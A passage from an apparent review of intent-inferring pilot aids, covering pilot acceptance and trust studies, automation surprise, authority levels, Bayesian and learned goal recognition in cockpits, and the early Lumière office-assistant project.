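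Only three of the 12 participants noticed that the promised takeover hadn't happened. Trust ratings averaged 4.23 on a seven-point scale and didn't differ significantly between the good and bad runs. Participants did the extra work, and Taylor and colleagues thought they were likely to blame themselves for any lapse. The study was too small to rule out a moderate loss of trust, and its aid followed a timetable and inferred nothing. But it suggests that users lose trust in an aid after a wrong action only if they recognise the mistake as the aid's, so their acceptance of an aid is weak evidence that it is accurate.

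Riley came closer to measuring rejection in experiments that Miller and Riley summarise. People played a computer game with two simultaneous tasks and could hand one of them to an automatic system. Riley varied the system's reliability and found that it strongly affected how much people used the system. University students soon stopped using the automation when it failed, but more than a third of the airline pilots kept using it throughout the failures. When errors had worse consequences, pilots relied on the automation less after its second failure. In these experiments, the automation failed at a task the player had handed over, rather than misreading the player's intent.

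### Right guesses that surprise

Suppose a helicopter crew decides to attack. The aid correctly infers this, but it replaces the copilot's flight page with a weapons page while the copilot is reading the altitude. The copilot then has to look for the altitude elsewhere.

Funk and Miller base their claim that automation surprises matter on their own experience, but pilots' comments also suggest it. According to the organisers' summary of the 1994 workshop behind the Wright Laboratory proceedings, aircrew were willing to have an electronic crew member if it gave them no surprises and they were always in charge. In the same volume, Zenyuh and colleagues report that pilots commonly ask, "What is the system doing to me now?" But those pilots were talking about flight management systems, which can surprise pilots even though they carry out programmed instructions and don't guess what the pilot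 wants.

The French Copilote Electronique project addressed this problem with a design rule that an aid should not look for the best possible solution if the pilot has no time to understand it. Joubert and colleagues, also in the Wright Laboratory volume, explain that pilots often compromise between the ideal response and the mental effort it takes. For example, a new route that saves 40 seconds may be worse than the old one if the pilot has to study it under fire. The rule is the designers' advice, not the result of an acceptance test.

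The 1998 helicopter pilots rated their display manager as almost always predictable, and this is the only measurement that bears directly on surprise. None of this evidence distinguishes surprising but correct actions from mistakes.

### Loss of control

Pilots also resisted an aid that didn't infer their intent at all. The British Mission Management Aid used fixed rules triggered by events, such as a fuel shortage or a new missile threat. Davies of British Aerospace, in the Wright Laboratory proceedings, describes how nine aircrew assessed it after watching it work through a simulated ground-attack mission. They chose one of three levels of authority for each task:

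- do it and don't tell me;
- do it and tell me;
- don't do it until I say so.

The aircrew were content for the machine to do basic monitoring without telling them. Eight of the nine wanted it to change the route only when told to. Three were uneasy about a machine choosing defensive measures, such as releasing decoys, and two about it arming weapons automatically. The aircrew readily let it manage fuel and time, but almost all resisted letting it manage the aircraft's position and electronic warfare.

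These are pilots' opinions after a hands-off demonstration, but they show that pilots can resist an aid even when it hasn't misread their intent. But two of the aircrew objected that the rerouting function ignored things they would normally consider, such as the weather, so some of the apparent wish for control may be reasonable doubt about the machine's competence.

Miller and Dorneich recall that operators were frequently unwilling to use associates in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override them. Their recollection covers several programmes but includes no figures. Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) quotes a researcher, Dr Rieth, who makes a similar point about controllers, saying that people are more likely to feel a loss of autonomy and competence when automation moves from supplying information to making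 decisions. The British aircrew accepted automation up to roughly the same point.

### Help nobody wanted

In a book chapter on human-machine etiquette, Christopher Miller recalls pilots saying that early versions of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate offered help far more readily than necessary. This is a designer's memory of pilots' comments, and he doesn't mention wrong inferences. An aid can correctly infer that a pilot is about to change radio frequency and still offer useless help if the pilot's hand is already on the dial.

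Davies noticed a related problem in the British demonstration, where interruptions risked overloading the pilot. He thought the aid needed a way to rank its messages and keep them from the pilot at crucial moments. Mitchell's group had seen the same reaction when a program gave satellite operators advice they hadn't requested.

Better inference could make this complaint more common, because a program that recognises more of a pilot's goals will have more opportunities to help. Its designers therefore also need a rule for when it should do nothing.

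### Why perfect inference might not be enough

Funk and Miller gave their 2001 paper the subtitle "Why Even Perfect Intent Inferencing Might Not be Good Enough". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fitting a system to its situation costs workload if the pilot does it and predictability if the machine does.
2. In complex situations, probably no division of this work removes both costs.
3. People in dangerous jobs judge automation by whether it behaves as they expect, as well as by whether it is right.
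4. An aid that acts without explanation doesn't show the pilot which goal it is acting on.
5. Research on aircrews had found that a "strong but silent" human partner causes trouble, and a silent machine will too.
6. Pilots will therefore trust an aid more if they can state their intent, correct the aid and see it respond.

They concluded that inferred intent should not be the only thing that determines how a system adapts, even if the inference is always right.

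The first two premises are Funk and Miller's three-way trade-off. Suppose an attack calls for six display changes. A pilot who makes them all takes six actions and gets no surprises. If the machine makes them, the pilot does nothing but may be surprised six times. The machine could also propose the whole set for the pilot to accept with one button, which takes one action and a moment's reading, and the pilot then expects the changes. Many such mixtures are possible. Training can also make the machine's changes more familiar, so the trade-off isn't fixed.

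A car journey illustrates the fourth premise. The driver and a passenger agree that they need milk, and the navigation system then directs them to turn right. Even if the system has correctly detected the change of plan, the driver can't tell whether the turn leads to the shop or belongs to the old route. This is a good argument about advice, which a pilot has to decide whether to follow. It is weaker for displays, because a weapons page that suddenly appears makes the system's inference fairly obvious.

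The fifth premise is an analogy between a silent copilot and a silent machine. A silent copilot is a problem partly because they may have noticed something and not mentioned it. A machine that silently checks the fuel may not cause the same trouble, and the British aircrew were happy for that sort of job to be done silently.

Funk and Miller base the conclusion on helicopter pilots' acceptance of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which tracked intent imperfectly. They suggest that the task-awareness display may have helped. The pilots' acceptance is some evidence that perfect inference isn't necessary, but it doesn't support the subtitle's suggestion that perfect inference would be insufficient. Although no one has built a perfect aid, researchers could imitate one in a simulator by assigning the pilot a goal and giving the aid the same goal. Funk and Miller report no such test.

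They also say that making such a system too autonomous is a critical mistake, and admit that they did so "to some extent" on the Pilot's Associate. Their admission deserves weight because they worked on the project. But they describe no incident and cite no pilots, so it's impossible to tell how much of the trouble came from autonomy and how much from poor inference.

### The case for silent adaptation

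The best argument for letting an aid act without being asked is Oppermann's finding that users seldom adjust adaptable systems. In combat, a pilot who badly needs a different display may also have no time to ask for one. However, pilots spend far longer learning their equipment than most computer users do, so they may make more use of its options.

*Comparison brain based adaptive system and manual adaptable system invoking automation* supports the case for aids that act without asking. It describes an adaptive system that used people's brainwaves to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. In a second experiment, people allocated the tasks themselves, and those in control reported higher workload and did worse at managing resources. Compared with the manual system, the adaptive one led to lower workload and better awareness of the gauge settings. Because the two systems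 were tested in separate experiments, other differences between them could explain part of the result.

Letting an aid act silently is easiest to defend when its mistakes do little harm. If it brings up the wrong map, the pilot loses a moment, but if it releases decoys the pilot was saving, they can't be recovered.

### Rules for a well-behaved associate

Lockheed's team began work on the Pilot's Associate by agreeing on ten commandments for its behaviour. Miller (2000), in *Rules of Etiquette, or How a Mannerly AUI should Comport Itself*, reports that the ten came down to two, both familiar from the programme's Principles of Interaction: the pilot is always in charge, and the associate must save more effort than it takes to control. ("AUI" stands for adaptive user interface.)

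The second commandment implies a minimum accuracy for an aid that acts unasked. Suppose a correct action saves the pilot *s* seconds, a wrong one takes *c* seconds to notice and undo, and the aid is right with probability *p*. The pilot gains time on average only if *ps* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, so *p* must be greater than *c*/(*s* + *c*). If a correct action saves four seconds and a wrong one takes 12 to notice and undo, the aid has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. If the pilot can notice and undo a mistake in one second, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A quick undo button can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the aid's inference. This calculation covers only time, however, and a wrong display at the wrong moment can do much more harm than a delay.

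William Rouse proposed another rule, the "First Law of Adaptive Aiding", under which a computer may take tasks from a person but not give them back unless asked. Taylor and colleagues endorse it, but they also cite research showing that people get worse at noticing automation failures when a machine does a task for a long time, and that short periods of manual work help prevent this. Following the rule may therefore make pilots less alert to failures, even though it keeps them content.

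Miller's own list has ten rules of etiquette, which he introduced as "a wild stab" meant to start a discussion. Several answer the complaints pilots made:

- For wrong guesses, the system should get many things right for each mistake, avoid repeating mistakes, and make them very easy to correct.
- For surprises, it should be able to explain what it is doing and why.
- For unwanted help, it should not do something just because it can, and should keep track of what the user already knows.

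These rules often conflict, because an explanation that prevents a surprise may also be an unwanted interruption. In the helicopter programme, Miller and colleagues dealt with such conflicts by asking pilots and engineers to compare the display manager's design goals in pairs. Suppose a pilot judges that showing needed information is three times as important as keeping it in its usual place, and that keeping it there is twice as important as avoiding clutter. The weights are then 6:2:1, and the software can use them to choose between imperfect arrangements. Miller thought this weighting had helped pilots accept the system even when it made mistakes, and that designers could use it to tune a system to individual pilots.

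### Showing the intent, or asking for it

Human crew members keep each other informed mostly by volunteering short statements. Lucas and colleagues, in the Wright Laboratory proceedings, analysed video recordings of experienced crews in a simulator of the Tornado, a two-seat attack aircraft. Navigators started more exchanges than pilots, mainly with statements that kept both of them up to date. The crews asked relatively few questions and never contradicted each other, which the researchers took as a sign of trust.

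Miller writes that adding the helicopter's task-awareness display seems to have improved performance and, even more, aircrews' acceptance of the aid. But the 1998 trials didn't isolate the display's effect.

Miller and Dorneich consider an off switch a crude remedy for wrong inferences. They suggest letting users approve a display change, warning them before it happens, telling them afterwards, and giving them a quick way to restore the previous display. Approval prevents most surprises but requires an action each time, while restoring the previous display takes effort only when the user dislikes the change.

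Delegation goes further, because the pilot names a task and the computer works out the details. McCoy and Boys's "fence check" was an early example. CASSY, a German cockpit assistant, let pilots set a radio frequency by saying the station's name. Gerlach and Onken report in the Wright Laboratory volume, without giving ratings, that pilots in flight tests accepted CASSY well and considered its warnings justified. Miller and Riley wanted helicopter crews to be able to set goals for the associate, which would then choose how to achieve them within limits the crew had authorised. They wanted the associate never to require this input, because stating a goal also takes effort.

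The earlier sum shows when delegation is worth that effort. If the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, saves four seconds when right and loses 12 when wrong, it saves an average of 2.4 seconds each time it acts. A spoken command saves the full four seconds, less the time it takes to say, so it is better than the aid's guess if the pilot can say it in under 1.6 seconds. But this assumes the pilot always remembers to ask. A pilot who asks only half the time saves less than two seconds on average, however short the command, and would do better with the guess. Oppermann's finding suggests that forgetting, or not bothering, is a serious possibility.

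### Experiments on who should decide

In the most relevant recent experiment, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*) tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flying hours. On a desktop simulator, the aviators watched for warning lights, answered radio calls, tracked a moving target and managed fuel, all at once. Software estimated their workload from the current mix of tasks but didn't infer their goals. It selected a task to automate when the estimate got too high and one to give back when the estimate got too low.

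Each aviator did four ten-minute runs. In the forced runs, the software made the change itself, and so broke Rouse's law whenever it returned a task to the aviator. In the voluntary runs, it suggested the change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In half the runs of each kind, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for automation.

| Average result | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, with panel | Voluntary, with panel |
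|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score (%) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Rated performance of the automation (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

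Letting the aviators decide clearly improved their understanding. Some of that gain may come from the test itself, since one question covered which tasks the software had automated, and people who had operated the switches themselves would remember that more easily.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary changes increased trust. Their main evidence is that aviators spent less time watching automated tasks, but only the difference for the fuel task was significant after correction for multiple tests. Trust ratings hardly changed. Less watching may be a sign of trust, but it could also be complacency, because the automation was designed to perform the fuel task at only about 80 per cent.

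Their recommendation to hide the panel in normal operations is harder to accept. They report that the panel increased workload and that hiding it improved both understanding and prediction. But in their own table, average scores on the workload questionnaire were almost the same with and without the panel, and prediction was much better with it. Multitasking scores, where higher is better, were also higher with the panel, at 0.76 and 0.83 compared with 0.62 and 0.64. The panel also let aviators adjust how the software made its decisions, so showing or hiding it changed their control as well as their information.

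Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose the level of transparency was no better than fixing it. This gives little support to Vogl and colleagues' suggestion to provide explanations on demand.

Studies outside the cockpit don't settle whether the person or the machine should decide. Aviation Today reports that adaptable automation did not harm air traffic controllers' workload or performance, unlike the manual control in the brainwave study. A small, exploratory laboratory experiment on assembly work with a robot, *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), found no consistent advantage for either arrangement. Trust in the robot rose over time and became more similar across the conditions. If pilots behave the same way, short trials will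 exaggerate the effect of an unfamiliar design.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined results from experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Johnson counts any dynamic reallocation of work between people and machines as adaptive automation, so the average is stronger evidence for flexible automation in general than for machines that decide for themselves.

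### Error rates and rejection

None of these studies varied how often an aid misread its user's intent and then measured how many people stopped using it. The claim that misread intent drove crews away needs this kind of evidence, ideally showing that more frequent errors lead to more rejection. Riley's experiments come closest, but they varied how reliably a machine did a task that the player had already given it.

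A simulator study could supply the missing figures. Researchers would assign each crew its goals, so that they knew the crew's intent, and have the aid act on the wrong goal in 0, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of cases. Half the crews would be able to see and correct the goal the aid inferred. The crews whose aid made no errors but did not show the inferred goal would test Funk and Miller's argument directly. The study would have to last several weeks, with crews free to switch the aid off, because people may tolerate an annoying system for an afternoon.

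## Probabilistic and learned goal recognition in the cockpit, 1988–2026

An aid that sometimes misreads its crew would be easier to tolerate if it held back when the evidence was weak. OPAL had no good way to do that. Its plan-goal graph could show that a burst of full power was consistent with both an attack and a withdrawal, but not that one was three times as likely as the other. A template that counts signs has a similar weakness, because three signs out of four trigger the task however unlikely it is in that mission.

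From the late 1980s, some researchers instead gave each candidate goal a probability and revised it as evidence came in.

### Revising the odds of a goal

Suppose a helicopter crew is on a reconnaissance flight, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a crew at this stage is about to attack. The odds are 1 to 9. The helicopter then drops behind a ridge, which in this invented example is five times as likely if the crew means to attack as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

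P(attack | clue) / P(no attack | clue) = [P(attack) / P(no attack)] × [P(clue | attack) / P(clue | no attack)]

The odds become 5 to 9, a probability of 36 per cent. If the copilot then switches on a targeting sensor, and that is four times as likely before an attack, the odds become 20 to 9, or 69 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure, called the prior. The same two clues would give 95 per cent with a prior of 50 per cent, but only 17 per cent with a prior of 1 per cent.

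Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two clues are independent given the goal. A crew hiding from a threat might also drop behind a ridge and switch on the sensor to look for it. If crews that descend usually switch on the sensor anyway, the second clue might be only 1.2 times as likely under an attack as otherwise, and the probability of an attack would rise only from 36 to 40 per cent.

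Designers can compare the probability of an inferred goal with the accuracy at which the aid starts to save the pilot time. If that threshold is 75 per cent, the aid should not change the screens when the probability is 69 per cent. If the threshold is 20 per cent because mistakes are quick to undo, the aid could act on the first clue.

The final probability depends on the ratios used. If the first ratio should have been two instead of five, the probability is 47 per cent, not 69. Experts can estimate the ratios, or a program can calculate them from counts in recorded flights.

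### Three goals in a NASA prototype

Greg Cooper, Eric Horvitz and Renwick Curry built an early program of this kind for NASA's Ames Research Center. Their 1988 memorandum, *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems*, reviews logical and probabilistic methods and describes a prototype that tracked three competing pilot goals. They wanted to use the leading goal to choose what to show the pilot.

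Horvitz, who later applied related ideas to desktop software, published snapshots of two runs. In one, the program had only the priors and the phase of flight. The other run added only two observations, one between time periods 6 and 7 and one between periods 7 and 8, and the program revised the probabilities of the goals in response.

Only the evidence differed, so the comparison isolates its effect. It shows that the arithmetic behaves sensibly over time, but confirming that the estimates were right would require a record of what real pilots were trying to do.

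### Simulating how a person carries out a plan

Goldman and colleagues developed their model at Honeywell in 1999. They wanted to help people through industrial emergencies, when operators often follow several procedures at once. In an influential earlier theory, Henry Kautz and James Allen looked for the smallest set of plans that covered all the observed actions. That approach treats a common plan and a very rare one as equally good explanations if each covers the same actions.

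Goldman and colleagues started from the way a person carries out plans:

1. The person adopts one or more goals and chooses a method for each.
2. Every action whose earlier steps are complete goes into a pending set.
3. The person picks one action from the set and does it.
4. That action leaves the set, any actions it has made possible join it, and the person picks again.

To recognise a plan, the program runs this process in reverse. It finds the combinations of goals, methods and choices that could have produced the observed actions, and weighs them by their probabilities. The designer has to supply the probabilities that a person adopts each goal, chooses each method, and picks each pending action.

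The pending set allows for interleaved plans, whereas a strict script would treat a switch between tasks as an error. On the imaginary space station, an operator opens the first access panel and then checks the temperature. No single plan in the library includes both actions, so the operator must be raising the temperature and also pursuing more power, more oxygen or both. The next steps of these plans are to start a generator and to turn up the thermostat. The model gives each about a 47 per cent chance of coming next, leaving 5 per cent for everything else.

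The pending set also lets the model quantify the evidence from not seeing an action. After the operator opens the panel and starts the generator, more power and more oxygen each have a 64 per cent probability of being a goal. These add up to more than 100 per cent because the operator may want both. The last step of the oxygen plan would now be pending. If the operator checks the temperature instead, the probability of the oxygen goal falls to 48 per cent, and if the operator then turns up the thermostat, it falls to 31 per cent.

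This only works if the observer sees everything. If a faulty sensor missed the oxygen switch, the program would assign more and more probability to the wrong goal. Time in the model also advances one action at a time, so a minute of inactivity provides no evidence. Goldman and colleagues suggest making an action more likely the longer it has been pending, though their examples treat all pending actions as equally likely.

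The program accounts for events in the world through the goals they prompt. In one example, the crew adopts the goal of more power when, and only when, it is preparing for a spacewalk, which has a probability of 50 per cent. Given a spacewalk, the probability that the crew's first action is opening the second panel rises from 15 to 29 per cent, because only a power plan uses that panel. The probability for the first panel rises less, from 29 to 39 per cent, because the oxygen plan uses it too.

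The model also distinguishes the aid's actions from the operator's. Suppose two equally likely plans both start with action *a*. One continues with *b* and *c*, the other with *d* and *e*. After *a*, each has a probability of 67 per cent, again because the operator may be pursuing both. If the operator does *b*, the first plan becomes certain and the second falls to 33 per cent. If the aid does *b*, neither probability changes, but *c* is now possible and the program assigns it the same probability it had assigned to *b*.

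Goldman and colleagues tested all their examples on a working program, but they offered their work as a formal model and didn't claim it was efficient. Two of the model's limitations matter in a cockpit. It assumes that a person adopts all their goals at the start of an episode, and that the facts prompting those goals are fixed then too. A pilot who abandons a reconnaissance flight to fight changes goals partway through, which is when OPAL was likely to do worst. The model also doesn't represent changes in the state of the world, so neither the operator's actions nor the aid's can alter it.

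### Learning eight tasks from recorded flights

Before a hidden Markov model takes in new evidence, it adjusts its old estimate for the chance that the pilot's goal has changed. In the helicopter example, suppose a crew that is attacking has a 90 per cent chance of still attacking a minute later, and a crew that isn't has a 5 per cent chance of having begun. Without new evidence, the estimated probability that the crew is attacking would fall from 69 per cent to 64 after one minute and 59 after two.

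The group at Purdue used such a model to infer what the autopilot was doing. Suck and Fortmann (2016), in *Aircraft Pilot Intention Recognition for Advanced Cockpit Assistance Systems*, used one to infer the pilots' intentions. Their work was part of A-PiMod, a European project that aimed to replace conventional automation with something more like a virtual crew member.

Six professional crews flew scenarios of about 15 minutes in a simulator with an Airbus A320 layout, starting in the descent. They had to change the programmed route, divert to another airport or abandon an approach. An expert then reviewed the recordings and marked which of eight tasks the crew was doing at each moment: monitoring, arming the spoilers, setting the flaps or thrust, changing speed, heading or altitude, or setting up the approach.

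The program learned its probabilities by counting how often one task followed another and how often each button, knob or lever was used in each task. Suck and Fortmann adjusted the counts to give combinations missing from the training data a low probability instead of zero, so a pilot who worked in a slightly unusual way would not make the program fail.

On two recordings held out for testing, the program's most probable task disagreed with the expert's label 0.69 per cent of the time. Because much of the data was plain monitoring, Suck and Fortmann also calculated the error for the other seven tasks alone, which was 0.39 per cent. These are by far the best figures for any system of this kind, and Suck and Fortmann attribute them to how predictable the tasks and actions were.

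The figures look less impressive when the tasks are compared with the evidence, since a pilot who turns the altitude dial is changing altitude almost by definition. GT-CATS had to infer which mode the pilot was preparing to use by turning the same dial, and an associate would need to infer why the crew was descending. A-PiMod's developers hoped to catch conflicts between crew and automation, such as the one in the Nagoya crash, but the eight tasks included neither landing nor abandoning a landing.

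An error rate measured over time can also hide delays. In half an hour of flight, 0.69 per cent is about 12 seconds, which could be one long mistake or two dozen half-second delays. The program tended to recognise a task slightly after the expert's label began. Suck and Fortmann suggest this was because the expert could see a pilot reaching for a control, which the program could not detect.

### Evidence from eyes, hands and voices

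A program that tracks where pilots look might recognise their task before they touch anything. Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich tried this in a simulator of a helicopter whose crew also directs several drones. *Aufgabenzentriertes Pilotenassistenzsystem mit maschineller Tätigkeitserkennung und Workload-Abschätzung* (Honecker, 2021) describes the resulting recogniser, which uses button presses, touchscreen inputs, flight control movements, eye tracking, mission state, and microphones that detect whether a pilot is talking but not the words.

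Honecker used a simplified form of Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability. For each task, an observation contributes three numbers that add up to one: belief that the pilot is doing the task, doubt, and ignorance. When a sensor fails, for example because a hand blocks the eye tracker, the program records complete ignorance rather than evidence that the pilot is equally likely to be doing the task or not.

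In an invented example, a glance at the map gives a belief of 0.5 that the pilot is planning a route, and 0.5 ignorance. A tap on the map gives 0.6 belief and 0.4 ignorance. Combining the two leaves 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 ignorance, so belief rises to 0.8. If a third observation gives 0.5 doubt and 0.5 ignorance, the rule discards the share that contradicts the earlier belief and rescales the rest, which lowers belief to 0.67. In the simulator, evidence such as a button press also fades with time.

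The method doesn't need a prior probability for each task, which saves a lot of work in a model with more than 200 tasks. But the program then can't discount a task for being rare unless an engineer encodes its rarity as evidence about the situation.

Honecker compared the output with tasks that experts had recorded. The two still differed widely over periods of a few hundred milliseconds, but averaging over longer periods brought the output closer to the broader mission tasks that Honecker expected. Averaging makes the result more believable but delays it. Delay was already a weakness of OFMspert, whose inferences about an operator's purpose were most certain once the operator had nearly finished.

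Eye movements were one reason the recogniser split tasks into fragments. In *Clustering to Determine Interconnected Activities in Supervisory Control Tasks of Pilots*, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2023) ran it in a fast-jet simulator with 11 participants, most of them gamers or simulator enthusiasts with little flying experience. People supervising a drone look back and forth between the drone's camera, the map and their own aircraft's instruments, and the recogniser reported a new task every time the gaze moved. It recognised "start the camera stream", for example, but not that this and a dozen other fragments were all part of identifying one missile site.

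They grouped the fragments with a standard clustering algorithm and compared the groups with what participants said they had been doing. When they first used the task model to arrange the data, the match scored at least 9 out of 10 on visual inspection. They still concluded that the method wasn't reliable enough. It didn't clearly separate short tasks done in parallel, and it needed the finished recording, so it couldn't run during a flight. Their conclusion is more informative than the scores, which depend on a subjective judgment of how similar the charts look.

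### A helicopter associate that steps in by degrees

*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a complete associate that includes the same kind of recogniser. The associate breaks the mission plan into small tasks, records which ones the crew has done, and estimates how much the remaining tasks will demand of eight mental resources, such as reading text or judging positions. It looks for a task the crew has neglected, a coming peak in workload, or a sudden event such as a threat to a drone.

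The associate's response depends on what the crew is doing. If the crew is already working on the problem, the associate leaves it alone. If the crew isn't working on the problem but could handle it, the associate draws attention to it. If one more task would be too much, the associate simplifies the work, for instance by offering a solution at the press of a single button. It takes over a task only when the crew can't handle it and the risk is high.

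In one trial, a heavily loaded helicopter was taking off as enemy troops approached. The pilot was flying a difficult departure while checking the helicopter's position on the map. He or she hadn't finished the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the defences against missiles and radar, so the associate completed it. The pilot later rated the intervention 6 out of 7 for support and timing.

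Brand and Schulte went through 45 interventions with the trained military pilots who had flown the missions:

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| They clearly understood the type of help | 78% |

These ratings are good for an associate that was allowed to take over tasks, an ability the 1998 trials of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate didn't test. About ten of the 45 interventions were not clear to the pilots, and Brand and Schulte want later versions to announce in advance who will do what.

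The ratings measure usefulness, not whether the associate correctly recognised the pilot's activity. Completing an overdue checklist is helpful whatever the pilot is doing. The 45 cases also leave out occasions when the associate should have stepped in and didn't, perhaps because it wrongly inferred that the crew was dealing with the problem. Brand and Schulte's study was exploratory and didn't compare versions of the system, so the recogniser's contribution remains unknown.

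### Working out the plan in flight

Brand and Schulte's associate takes the crew's goal from the mission plan, much as GT-CATS took it from the clearance. In *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, Künzel and Schulte (2023) point out that when the situation changes unexpectedly, the plan goes out of date and the assistant can no longer help. They propose inferring the goal by a method called plan recognition as planning.

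Such a program generally works out how a sensible pilot would reach each candidate goal from the present situation, then checks which of these plans the pilot's actions fit. Suppose a helicopter could be heading for either of two landing zones. It turns, and the turn adds four minutes to the quickest route to the northern zone but nothing to the route to the southern one. If the designer assumes that each wasted minute halves the likelihood of a choice, a pilot heading for the southern zone is 16 times as likely to make the turn as one heading for the northern zone. With equal priors, the probability that the goal is the southern zone is then 94 per cent.

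With this method, engineers don't have to write out every plan in advance, which was one of the hardest parts of using the plan-goal graph. But they must describe the aircraft and its surroundings well enough for the program to plan. If the pilot turned to avoid a storm that wasn't on the program's map, the 94 per cent figure would be badly wrong.

Künzel and Schulte intended to use partially observable Markov decision processes, which are models for planning a series of decisions when the true state is uncertain. Their 2023 paper describes the concept and leaves experiments for later. According to Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Publikationen*, in June 2025 they presented an evaluation of a system for inferring helicopter pilots' intent.

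*Towards Intelligent Companion Systems in General Aviation* (Jamakatel, Bercher and colleagues, 2023) applied plan recognition to ultralight aircraft, whose pilots usually fly alone. It used a hierarchical task network, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones by any of several methods until it reaches single actions. The structure resembles a plan-goal graph, but it is uncertain which actions the pilot has taken, so the program attaches a degree of belief to each plan it recognises.

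They tested it on data from people flying in trials and judged it "reliable enough" for an assistant to use in tracking what the pilot was doing, and fast enough to run in real time. The reliability needed depends on what the assistant does. *FRICO* (Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam, 2023) describes an assistant that uses plan recognition to fit its flight guidance to the pilot's needs. A lone pilot can ignore a poor suggestion more easily than undo an action the assistant has already taken, so more errors are acceptable here than in Brand and Schulte's third stage.

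### How the operator wants the job done

All these programs infer what a pilot is doing or trying to achieve. Schneider (2020) argues in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* that researchers have neglected how the operator wants it done. Two pilots may both want to photograph a bridge, but one wants to stay hidden and the other to finish quickly. An aid that correctly infers the goal could still suggest a route that one of them dislikes.

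Schneider, who worked for the US Air Force, criticised the designers of associate systems for assuming that operators wanted to reach their goals by the methods in the graph. Schneider also objected that the model of intent was hard for operators to see, and so hard to correct when it was wrong. The second criticism is a little unfair to the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, whose four buttons let pilots change the inferred task, though they didn't show why the system had inferred it.

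Schneider instead estimated how operators currently rank the qualities their work should have. People flew simulated drone missions with disturbances designed to shift their priorities, and reported their rankings along the way. A program then learned to predict the rankings from the situation. Schneider calls its accuracy "heuristically acceptable", meaning it met thresholds chosen by judgement. Rankings reported during the mission are a more reliable ground truth than an outsider's reading of the log, although asking for them may prompt people to think about priorities they would not otherwise have had.

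### Pilot aids with language models and machine learning

Many newer aids estimate the pilot's mental state or predict a single decision, and leave the wider goal to the procedure. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, review several, including these three:

| Aid | What it estimates | Main inputs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveCoPilot | The pilot's mental workload | Brain imaging and behaviour | Eight licensed pilots doing preflight procedures in virtual reality | Pilots spent more time in the best range for memory and perception, and finished sooner |
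| Cognitive Shadow | Whether the pilot will land or go around | 15 features of the approach | Three experienced pilots | About 89% of decisions predicted by individual models, 100% by a group model |
| HARVIS | Whether the approach calls for a go-around | Flight data and eye movements | Seven professional pilots | Better and quicker decisions to go around |

AdaptiveCoPilot is the only one of these systems built on a large language model, which it uses to choose whether to give guidance as text, sound or pictures, and how much to give. The choice follows rules that came from work with three expert pilots. The system doesn't have to infer the pilot's goal, because the pilot is working through a known procedure. Its developers compared it with a version that varied the guidance at random, which tests whether adapting to the pilot helps more than variation alone. Neither the Ally experiment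 nor the 1998 helicopter trials had such a control.

The Cognitive Shadow learns how a pilot usually decides and notifies the pilot when a decision departs from that pattern. Both accuracy figures come from only three pilots, so they are weak evidence about pilots in general. Even at 89 per cent accuracy, the system's prediction would differ from the pilot's decision about 11 times in every 100. If a pilot makes one poor decision in 100, at least ten of those 11 notifications would be false alarms. A departure from the pattern may also be a good response to an unusual approach.

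The recent cockpit tests that Causse and colleagues describe took place in simulators, so they don't establish whether aids now in service infer intent or wait for explicit commands.

Language models also make it easier for pilots to state their goals. According to the Munich publication list, Künzel and three colleagues presented a dialogue system for helicopter cockpits, based on a language model, in May 2025, a month before the evaluation of intent recognition. Such a system can work together with intent recognition, because a spoken statement can be treated in Bayes' rule as a very strong clue. If a pilot is 100 times as likely to say "we're attacking" when it is true than when it is false, one sentence raises a 10 per cent prior to 92 per cent, while the ridge and the sensor together raised it only to 69. An aid whose estimate is 36 per cent could also ask the pilot. Because the question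 takes some of the pilot's attention, it is worth asking only when the answer would change what the aid does next.

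## From the Office Assistant to AI agents that act on inferred goals

Eric Horvitz, who had helped build NASA's prototype for tracking pilots' goals, later applied the idea to office software. In 1993 he and colleagues at Microsoft Research began Lumière, a project to infer what users were trying to do and what help they needed. *Lumiere Project* lists the pilot work among Lumière's predecessors. A wrong guess does less harm in a spreadsheet than in a helicopter, but the goal is harder to infer because office workers have no mission plan or clearance for a program to read.

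Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998), in *The Lumière Project*, began by studying how well people could infer a software user's goals. Volunteers worked through tasks in Excel, believing that an experimental help system was following their progress. Human experts in another room were actually watching their screens and typing the advice, without knowing what the tasks were. The experts could identify the volunteers' goals, sometimes after a period of confusion, but they were usually unsure.

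Volunteers took bad advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned, even when these had nothing to do with their task. The experts took this behaviour as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began to phrase suggestions conditionally, such as "if you are trying to do this, then...".

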